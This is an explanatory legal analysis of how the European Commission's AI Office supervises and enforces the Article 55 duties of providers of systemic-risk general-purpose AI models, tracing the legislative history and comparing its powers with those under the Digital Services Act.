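# How the EU AI Office supervises and enforces the duties of providers of systemic-risk AI models

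## What Article 55 requires and who checks it

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models to test them, reduce the large-scale risks they pose, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and dates from June 2024. The EU's legislators amended it in July 2026 through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left Article 55 as it was. The law firm Osborne Clarke shows this in a marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

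Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Chapter V deals with the models inside them. National authorities supervise most systems, but only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the rules on models, which it does through its AI Office.

### Which models and which companies

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. The legal definition contains no number, but the European Commission's guidelines give a rough threshold. According to the summary in the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training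 a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much computation, so many models qualify. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The provider is the company or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A model can reach the market through a download, a cloud service, an API (an interface through which other companies' software calls the model) or the provider's own application. The Commission also counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it only internally, for work that is essential to a service it sells or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Most firms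 that adapt another company's model are not providers, because they become providers only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

It remains unsettled whether Chapter V covers an American developer that sells a model only in the United States when a customer there builds the model into an application and sells that application in Europe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference website on the Act, thinks the developer may well be covered, based on a passage in the Act's preamble, but notes that this has yet to be confirmed in practice.

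Article 55 covers only general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Article 3 sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models; it must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and it must be able to spread at scale through products that use the model. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission's examples when enforcement began included incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, cyberattacks, people losing control of a model, harmful manipulation, and dangers to fundamental rights.

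No one can measure a model's "high-impact capabilities" directly, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rough threshold for counting as general-purpose. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue in that notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The extra duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, they end when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

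The training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP can diverge from the definition it stands in for. What counts as "most advanced" changes as new models are released, but the threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it, which the Act requires when technological change makes that necessary. An older model can therefore exceed the threshold while being well behind the most advanced models. The provider's right to contest the classification presumably exists for cases like this.

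The Act also leaves unclear how far the duties apply before a model reaches the market. It exempts research, testing and development done before that point. But the two-week notification period starts when a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold, which can be in the middle of training, and Article 55 lists development among the sources of risk that a provider must assess.

### The four duties

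The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the short article in full. The article gives no examples, so the ones that follow are illustrations.

The first duty is to test the model, using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This has to include adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider has to document the results. A provider might, for instance, hire chemists to try to coax instructions for a nerve agent out of its model and record which attempts got past the safeguards. (The Act calls this "model evaluation". It uses the same word for the AI Office's own examination of a model under Article 92, which is a different thing. "Evaluation" on its own means the Office's examination from here on.)

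Second, the provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. If the tests show that a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software, for example, the provider would have to assess how likely serious misuse is and reduce the risk, perhaps by limiting those capabilities to security researchers whose identity it has checked. The duty covers risks from the model's development, release and use, so it continues after launch.

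Third, the provider must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition depends on the outcome, if an assistant built on the model gave a patient a lethal dosage, the error would qualify if the patient died but probably not if a nurse caught it in time.

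That definition is also odd because it refers to a malfunctioning AI *system*. Legislators wrote it for applications, but Article 55 applies it to models. A provider that supplies a model to thousands of other companies may not be the first to hear that one of those companies' applications has hurt somebody.

The last duty is to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The most valuable thing to steal is the file of weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies it can run the model without the provider's safeguards. A provider might therefore limit how many employees can access the weights and set up an alarm for unusually large files leaving the data centre.

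These duties add to those that apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page from its online edition of the Act, lists the basic duties: technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers that release their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

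### The Code of Practice

Article 55 uses open-ended terms such as "state of the art", "adequate" and "without undue delay". It does not list the tests a provider must run, give a deadline in days for reporting an incident, or set a level of risk at which a provider must hold a model back. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is meant to supply these details. It is voluntary and offers specific measures a provider can adopt to show that it meets its obligations. The Act gave the AI Office the task of getting such a code written, with support from civil society, industry and academia. The Office could also invite providers and national authorities to take part. A provider that has signed the code, in whole or for one chapter, is called a signatory.

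Providers "may rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Complying with such a standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities would start by assuming it meets the obligations the standard covers. The Future of Life Institute points out that the Code gives no such presumption. Signing it gives a provider a recognised way to make its case, but the Commission can still find that the provider has broken the law.

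A provider that does not sign the Code owes the same four duties, but has to devise its own method of meeting them. It must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and explain why they are adequate, and the Commission judges whether they are.

The practical difference may be larger. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code, and says they will benefit from increased trust. The Future of Life Institute infers that outsiders who can draw attention to a breach will matter more as a result. That seems right, because a supervisor that mainly checks a company against the Code depends on others to notice what the Code misses. Going by the Institute's list of grounds for a fine, breaking a promise in the Code is not in itself an offence, so the Commission would have to find a breach of the Act before fining a signatory.

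### Who decides what

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce Chapter V. It also requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office. No national regulator can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 or order its model off the market.

The Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency. Article 3 defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. Day to day, the Office monitors providers, talks to them and examines models. The Commission takes the formal steps, and a company that disputes one is in dispute with the Commission. These steps include demanding information, deciding whether a model carries systemic risk, requesting measures and imposing fines.

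The European Artificial Intelligence Board consists of one representative from each member state, one of whom chairs it. The AI Office attends its meetings without a vote and serves as its secretariat. The Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but Article 92 does not require the Board's consent. The Board also gives the Commission its opinion on warnings from the scientific panel.

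The panel is a group of experts (60 of them, according to The Brussels Times) whom the Commission selects for their technical knowledge. They must be independent of any AI provider, publish declarations of their interests and take no instructions from anyone. The panel advises the AI Office on methods for testing models and on which models carry systemic risk. Its main means of influence is the qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning it can send the Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel cannot open a case itself, and an alert does not oblige the Commission to act on the model.

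Every member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks whether toys and machines are safe to sell. These national authorities supervise most AI systems on their territory. If a bank uses a credit-scoring tool that one firm built on another firm's model, the national authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. An authority that needs help with its own work can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model provider. But according to The Brussels Times, the AI Office itself enforces the Act's transparency rules and its bans on certain practices for systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model, and for systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

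The public sees little of the information that providers submit. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and to request only the data they strictly need. The Commission must, however, publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

### When the rules apply

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to supervise model providers and fine them apply from 2 August 2026. Article 113, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended, sets the later date as the general one for the Act and lists exceptions. Chapter V, which contains Article 55, is one of them. The supervisory powers, in Articles 88 to 94, follow the general date because the exceptions do not include Chapter IX. The chapter on penalties applied early,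 except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates.

Article 111 gives providers of older models more time to comply. If they placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027. The Act defines placing on the market as *first* making a model available in the EU, so a model released there in spring 2025 keeps this grace period even if customers are still using it heavily in 2026.

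The Commission has increasingly severe powers over providers. It can ask a provider for documents and answers, and the AI Office can test the model. The Commission can also require the provider to fix, restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine providers that break the rules or refuse to cooperate, and it does not have to use every milder power first.

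## How the Commission came to supervise AI models, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's original proposal for the Act, from April 2021, covered AI systems and left their supervision to national authorities, as EU product-safety law does for other goods. It contained none of the Commission's current powers over models. Legislators settled most of the rules on models in the last months of 2023. By then the Commission had begun to supervise the largest online platforms itself under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Legislators gave it a similar role over models and left the supervision of AI systems to national authorities.

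The split is partly due to timing, but there are also practical reasons for it. A national authority can judge a bank's credit-scoring tool because the tool has a particular use in a particular country. A large model ends up in thousands of products across all 27 member states, few companies can build one, and testing it takes scarce expertise. If every national authority examined the same model, they would repeat each other's work and might reach different conclusions.

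### A proposal about uses

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones and required some openness about others. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the final deal, reports that the Commission expected 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk. Developers of the underlying models appeared only as suppliers who "should cooperate" with the companies building products. The Commission mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers.

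National authorities would enforce the rules. A board of national supervisors, chaired by the Commission, would advise. The Commission would decide a case only if one country objected to another's action against a product, or if the Commission thought the action broke EU law.

This design depended on every product having an intended purpose. *A law for foundation models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, explains why that failed for foundation models, as general-purpose AI models were usually called at the time. Such a model has countless possible purposes, many of which its developer never foresaw, so a law cannot base its rules for the model on one intended purpose.

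The Council, which represents the member states' governments and has a different country as chair every six months, was slow to change course. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI, and the French presidency then covered it when a system served a high-risk use. The Council's negotiating position of 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency, kept that approach but left the details to a later implementing act because governments disagreed about them. A developer could avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. National authorities would still enforce the rules, presumably because the rules still concerned high-risk uses, which those authorities would supervise anyway.

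OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier.

### Parliament's independent office

The European Parliament was still working on its position when its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed replacing the advisory board with an "AI Office". PYMNTS's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*, which relays reporting by the news site Euractiv, describes this as close to a new EU agency, with its own legal personality, money and staff. The Office would support enforcement and settle disputes between national authorities in cross-border cases. Conservative members of Parliament had earlier objected to an AI agency because of its cost, and Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments* adds that some member states had resisted one too.

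The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with the help of independent experts. Slaughter and May's *In the global race to regulate AI* gives the proposed maximum fine for these developers as €10 million or 2% of global annual revenue, whichever was higher.

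The European Parliament adopted amendments to make the AI Office "an independent body of the Union" with its seat in Brussels. Representatives of the national supervisors would run it, with one vote each, and the Commission would sit on the management board without a vote. The executive director could not take instructions from any government or other body. The Office would monitor foundation models, hold regular talks with their developers, keep a record of large training runs and publish guidelines on what counts as one.

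But the independent Office that Parliament wanted in June 2023 would mostly have advised and coordinated. Its listed tasks did not include ordering a company to change a model or fining it. Parliament left that to the national authorities and extended their market surveillance from AI systems to foundation models. National authorities could have opened a joint investigation if a suspected breach was widespread, or affected at least 45 million people in more than one country. The Office would have coordinated the investigation, but the national authorities would have kept the investigative powers.

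### The dispute of autumn 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text in meetings known as trilogues. At the 24 October 2023 trilogue, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), they seemed close to agreeing on stricter duties for only the most powerful models, and Parliament gave up its plan for one set of rules for all foundation models.

The idea of putting the Commission in charge became public over the next two weeks. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen*, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) told the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England that a European AI Office would enforce common rules for the most advanced models in all member states. She argued in the speech, reproduced by the Italian university LUMSA, that public authorities are ultimately responsible for people's safety and need powers to intervene where self-regulation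 is not enough.

On 7 November the Spanish presidency of the Council put this into legal form. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) summarises the plan, which would give the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce the duties on foundation models, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The Commission could demand access to a model, order the provider to comply and impose sanctions. The plan also included a scientific panel, according to Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models*. Most of the Commission's current powers over model providers are recognisable in that proposal.

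France, Germany and Italy objected. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were developing foundation models, and both companies had pressed for lighter rules. On 18 November 2023 the three governments circulated an informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the risks lie in applications of AI rather than in the technology, and that the law should leave room for European companies to compete. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier system.

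They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities, limits and test results. An "AI governance body" could write guidelines and check the cards, and the authority would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the breaches, a sanctions system could follow after an observation period and an impact assessment. The paper does not say whether the body would belong to the Commission, which may not have mattered much to them because the body would have so little to enforce.

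Parliament wanted the duties in the law itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* quotes Benifei, three days before the paper appeared, as saying that a possible way out of the deadlock was to remove foundation models from the text and leave them to a future AI council and implementing acts. He added that this was "not the desired scenario".

### The deal and the decision creating the Office

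The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. It kept the two tiers that the three governments had opposed, with binding duties in both. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the computing thresholds under discussion had ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 floating-point operations before the negotiators settled on 10^25.

The deal also introduced codes of practice, which gave industry part of what the three governments had wanted, but backed by legal duties and fines. Parliament got its binding rules but not its independent body. The AI Office would sit inside the Commission, much as Spain had proposed, and the board of member-state representatives would remain as an adviser. The same analysis traces the two tiers to the DSA, which puts basic duties on all platforms and heavier ones on the largest. It traces the provider's right to contest its classification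 to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for dominant technology companies.

The Commission set up the AI Office before the Act became law. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the Office inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the department for digital policy, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The first officials would come from within the department. The Office's tasks included investigating possible breaches and helping to prepare Commission decisions. It also had to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and help make the EU economy more competitive.

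### What Article 88 settles

Article 88 of the final Act sets out this arrangement and gives the Commission exclusive powers over models. The article, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, also leaves the Commission free to organise itself, so it could probably move the Office to another department or restructure it without amending the Act.

National authorities can still prompt the AI Office and the Commission to act. Suppose an authority suspects that the underlying model is causing a recruitment tool to reject applicants from certain backgrounds. If it cannot finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can request that information from the AI Office under Article 75(3), and the Office must provide it. Under Article 88(2), the authority can also ask the Commission to use its own powers on the provider, including testing the model or requiring changes,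 if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's work.

However, the authority can only ask the Commission to act. Article 88 sets no deadline for an answer and does not oblige the Commission to agree. If the Commission refuses, the authority cannot take over the case.

Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act, and the authority must take the complaint into account. The Future of Life Institute thinks this could cover breaches by model providers, which the authority could then raise with the Commission, though it notes that this reading has not yet been confirmed in practice.

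### Compared with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes the Commission the main supervisor of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's powers under the DSA and the AI Act overlap a good deal, but the DSA provides several that the AI Act lacks.

| Power | DSA, over the largest platforms | AI Act, over models |
|---|---|---|
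| Demand documents and answers | Yes (Article 67) | Yes (Article 91) |
| Inspect company premises | Yes (Article 69) | No |
| Examine the technology | Yes, including databases and algorithms (Article 72) | Yes, through an API or other means, including source code (Article 92) |
| Order interim measures | Yes (Article 70) | No |
| Make a company's promises binding | Yes (Article 71) | Yes, for systemic risks (Article 93) |
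| Order a product off the market | Not directly; it can ask a national regulator to seek a temporary block in court (Article 82) | Yes (Article 93) |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Article 74) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
| Periodic penalties for continued refusal | Up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day (Article 76) | No |

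The AI Office has no power of inspection, so it depends heavily on what a provider hands over. Under the DSA, Commission officials can enter a company's offices, copy its records and question staff about how an algorithm works. Under the AI Act, the Office can demand the results of a provider's safety tests, but it cannot enter the provider's offices to look for results that were left out. It can run its own tests on the model, but these would reveal little about whether managers ignored a warning before release. Parliament's 2023 text would have given national authorities a power of unannounced inspection, but for high-risk systems rather than models.

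The AI Act does not provide for interim measures against models, a gap that matters most in an emergency. Under the DSA, the Commission can order provisional measures when users risk serious damage and there is a preliminary case that the platform broke the law. The nearest substitute in the AI Act is the power to restrict a model's availability. This is stronger than anything the Commission can order directly under the DSA, but the AI Act does not make it a provisional remedy.

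Periodic penalties target a company that would rather pay a single fine than comply, because a daily charge adds up for as long as the company refuses. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider for withholding information or access, but it would presumably need a further decision to punish a refusal that continued after the fine.

The lower ceiling on fines is probably the least important of these differences, since 3% of a large technology company's turnover is still billions of euros. How readily the Commission uses its powers may matter more. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) points out that the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the DSA's duties taking effect for large platforms, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but the paper argues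 that they made platforms take the law more seriously.

### Inside the Commission or independent of it

Christoph's case for central enforcement rests on experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. National authorities enforce it, and critics have said some of them have too few staff and apply the rules inconsistently. If the Commission fines model providers directly, a company gains nothing by choosing a country with a weak regulator.

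An independent EU agency with its own power to fine would also have avoided the problems of having 27 enforcers. The reasons for choosing the Commission in particular were more practical. It already supervised some of the same companies under the DSA, and in its 2024 decision it told the AI Office to coordinate enforcement of the DSA and the AI Act. It could set up the Office in weeks by moving staff, whereas an agency would have needed its own budget and management, an expense that conservative members of Parliament had objected to. EU case law since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958 also limits how much discretion the EU can delegate to an agency, and deciding whether a model is too dangerous to sell involves a lot of discretion.

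In 2023, Benifei, Tudorache and then Parliament as a whole argued for an independent supervisor, free of political instructions. The Commission negotiates trade agreements with the countries where most of the large providers are based, and it wants European companies to build and adopt more AI. A fine or a withdrawal order could damage either aim, and the people who decide on it are responsible for both. The 2024 decision gives the Office a similar conflict, because it must promote AI as well as investigate AI companies. Just before that decision, the Office's autonomy was still a sensitive subject within the Commission, according to a Euractiv report relayed in Hackadayblog's *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024).

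Parliament's version would also have had problems, because the national supervisors controlling the management board would have come from countries with AI companies to protect, even though the amendments forbade them to take instructions. The legislators also did not adopt the halfway model used for the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF. OLAF is part of the Commission, but the law forbids its director-general to take instructions on investigations. The AI Act contains no such protection for the head of the AI Office.

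Member states have also remained wary of the Office's reach. The first Council draft of the 2026 amendment to the Act would have required the Office to open proceedings over certain AI systems whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reports that the next draft made this optional.

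## The 2024 law: how an inquiry starts and what information can be demanded

The AI Office can question a provider without a complaint, a warning or even a specific suspicion. Article 89 lets it take the steps needed to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. According to *Recital 162*, in the Act's preamble, the Office can investigate a possible breach on its own initiative, because of its monitoring results, or at a national authority's request.

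The Office can do some monitoring without the provider's cooperation. For example, an official might notice that the safety report a company publishes with a new model leaves out the biological-weapons tests described in the previous report. But companies hold most of the evidence relevant to Article 55, so the Office also relies on others to tell it where to look.

### Who can prompt an inquiry

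A provider can prompt an inquiry into itself by reporting a serious incident, as Article 55 requires. The report gives the Office the provider's account of the event and a basis for questions, but the Office does not have to open an inquiry. This source of information depends on the provider's judgement and honesty, because the provider usually decides whether an event was serious enough to report.

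Downstream providers, the Act's term for companies that build AI systems on a model, have a right to complain to the Commission about the model's provider. Under Article 89(2), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, they must give a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why they think the provider broke them. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also asks them to explain why they qualify as downstream providers and encourages them to attach evidence.

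The Future of Life Institute thinks these companies are well placed to help with enforcement, because they receive technical documentation and know the model better than most. This argument is more convincing for the basic duties in Article 53 than for those in Article 55. A customer quickly notices if documentation it needs is missing, but it will rarely see the provider's risk assessment or know how the provider protects the model's weights.

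Complaining also carries a commercial risk, because the complainant has to identify itself and its main product may depend on the provider. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially. However, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a case agrees that the accused provider may get access to them. The provider would normally see versions without business secrets, while its outside lawyers and experts could see the full documents.

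A complainant has few rights. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later wants to drop them, it must first let the complainant comment. The complainant has no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings, and Article 89 sets no deadline for answering a complaint.

National authorities that ask the Commission to act on a model also have no right to an answer by a set date. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set such a deadline only for AI systems that the Office supervises. For these, the Office has four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a suspected breach, and it must give reasons if it will not.

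Members of the public have no dedicated way to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, and the European Commission tells them not to use its general complaints tool for this. A university researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious could still write to the Office, which could follow up on its own initiative, but the researcher would have no right to a reply.

Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The Office cannot search a provider's premises for evidence about a model, so an engineer who tells it that an alarming test result exists gives it something specific to request. Article 87 of the Act extends the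 EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches, though it is less clear how much they would help an employee in California.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the scientific panel issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. An alert about classification would be most useful if a provider had failed to notify the Commission, or if a model had matched the most advanced models' capabilities with less training compute than the threshold.

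The alert must name a point of contact at the provider and describe the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The panel can add other information it considers relevant, including what its members have found themselves.

At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the Commission's rules for the panel. With 60 members, that means 31 votes. Because the rule counts members rather than votes cast, abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting against. The Commission justified this requirement by citing an alert's possible consequences for the provider. The panel can add more specific procedures, and it can correct or withdraw an alert after sending it.

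The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, as the Future of Life Institute points out. No other trigger for an inquiry into a model has such a deadline. The Office must also inform the Board before the Commission acts on the alert. Two weeks is too short to investigate much, so if the Office decides to act, it will probably request information.

### From dialogue to a formal request

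Article 91 governs requests for information. Before the Commission sends one, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act does not say what this dialogue involves, but both sides can use it to clear up simple matters. The Office might learn that the report it wants does not exist, or that the provider keeps the same information under another name. The provider might hand over what the Office needs without a formal request.

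The Office can choose whether to hold a structured dialogue, and a provider cannot demand one. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, an invitation to a dialogue restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can fine a provider for a breach, as does a request for information. A provider may also risk a fine for what it tells the Office during the dialogue, because Article 101 allows fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and does not clearly limit this to answers to a formal request.

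The Commission can request the documentation that the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The provider may therefore have to write new explanations or compile figures as well as send existing files.

The Commission can request information without suspecting a breach, and before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine. It can therefore put the same questions to many companies and compare the answers.

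However, Article 91 covers only requests to the model's provider. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can also demand information from others who are likely to have it, including firms that audited a platform. Under the AI Act, if an outside laboratory tested a model for its provider, the Commission has to ask the provider for the report. The Commission could invite the laboratory to talk, but Article 91 would not oblige it to answer.

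The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, though the Commission may decline. The panel has to give reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, which include advising on how to test and classify models. If a few members suspect that a model is dangerous but have only public information, the panel could ask the Commission to obtain the provider's test results, and vote on an alert once it has seen them.

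Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. There is no minimum deadline. A provider that needs more time must ask before the deadline passes and give reasons, and the Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation. The provider must send its answer digitally with a secure electronic signature. An unusable file counts as not received, but the Commission must give the provider a chance to fix it.

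The provider or its representative in the EU must supply the requested information. For a company, the people with legal authority to represent it must do this. Lawyers can answer on a client's behalf, but the client remains fully responsible, and can be fined, if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

### Whether a provider has to answer

Under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask a company for information in two ways. It can send a simple request, which the company is free to ignore, although the company risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Commission can also adopt a formal decision, which the company must answer but can challenge in court.

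Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply" the information. The European Commission's *Article 101* confirms that failing to comply with a request is a ground for a fine, separate from giving a bad answer. Providers also have a general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3).

The July 2026 amendments strengthen this reading. For the AI systems that the Office supervises, the new Article 75a introduces the usual distinction between simple requests and requests made by decision. The Office must tell a company that it has no obligation to answer a simple request, and must mention the right to go to court when it makes a request by decision. The legislators wrote these rules for systems and left Article 91 unchanged. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq also treats requests to model providers as binding and applies the distinction only to systems.

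In August 2026, the AI Office titled its first requests to model providers "Simple request for information". The lawyer Mätzler comments in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. The Office may have used the term loosely or borrowed it from another part of the Commission.

A title cannot remove a duty that the Act imposes, so a provider would take a considerable risk by ignoring one of these requests. Because the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent conduct, the provider could still argue that it understood "simple request" in its usual EU sense. It could add that Article 91 requires the Commission to warn of fines for bad answers but not for failing to answer, whereas under Article 92 a request for access to a model must mention the fine for refusing. The Commission could avoid this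 dispute by stating in each request that an answer is compulsory.

The form of a request also affects a provider's chances of challenging it in court. The Commission's procedural rules mention a formal decision for requests for access to a model, but not for requests under Article 91. EU courts look at a measure's legal effects rather than its name, so a provider could probably ask them to annul a binding request. They would probably reject a challenge to a truly voluntary one, because the provider could decline to answer it.

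If a provider does not answer a request for information, the Commission can start proceedings to fine it, or the AI Office can test the model itself on the ground that its information is insufficient. The Commission has pursued unanswered requests in other fields. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that the online marketplace Temu failed to comply with several requests under the EU's foreign subsidies law, and may have obstructed the investigation by doing so.

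The Office has stronger powers if the company also sells its own product based on its model, such as a chatbot. Under the July 2026 amendments, it can inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff about that product. It can use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing Article 55. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has ruled that the Commission cannot use documents from an inspection as evidence on an unrelated subject, although it can open a new inquiry because of what it saw. By analogy, the Office could at least learn from inspecting a chatbot which documents to request about the model. Inspections help less with American and Chinese companies that keep their research staff and records outside the EU.

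### What a request about Article 55 could cover

Suppose a downstream provider complains that a new model writes working attack software, even though the model's provider said its safeguards would prevent this. The Commission could start by asking for the full results of the provider's cybersecurity tests, including the unsuccessful runs, and for the exact version of the model tested. It could also ask what software the testers gave the model and how much time and computing power they allowed, because a model that fails a test after ten minutes may pass it if given ten hours.

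The Commission could then ask about the provider's risk thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it would add safeguards or delay a release. Article 55 does not explicitly require such thresholds, so a provider that has not signed the Code may not have documented any. The Commission could still ask how the provider decided the remaining risk was acceptable, who made the decision, and whether anyone changed the criteria after seeing the results. The answers would help it judge whether the provider had really assessed and mitigated the risk.

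The Commission could ask about security, including how many people can copy the model's weights, what happens when someone tries to download them, and what outside security testers found. It could also request the provider's log of reported misuse, including cases the provider decided were not serious. Without those cases, it would be hard to tell whether the provider applies the definition of a serious incident too narrowly.

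The first requests, in August 2026, covered similar topics. According to Mondaq, one group dealt with safety, security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of models after release.

### Limits on what the Commission can demand

Any additional information the Commission requests must be necessary for assessing compliance. Article 91 does not attach this condition to the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 already require, but Article 78's general limit to strictly necessary data still applies. In the example above, the Commission could easily justify asking for the cybersecurity tests, but would find it harder to justify asking for every message the company's safety team had sent in two years.

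Competition law shows how the courts might check this. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a request to a cement company because the Commission had described the suspected breaches too vaguely, although its questions were long and detailed. Neither the company nor the Court could tell whether the information was necessary. A request under Article 91 that gives its purpose only as "assessing compliance with Article 55" might face the same objection. The analogy is imperfect because Article 91 does not require the Commission to suspect a breach, but the duty to state a purpose would mean little if such a general phrase were enough.

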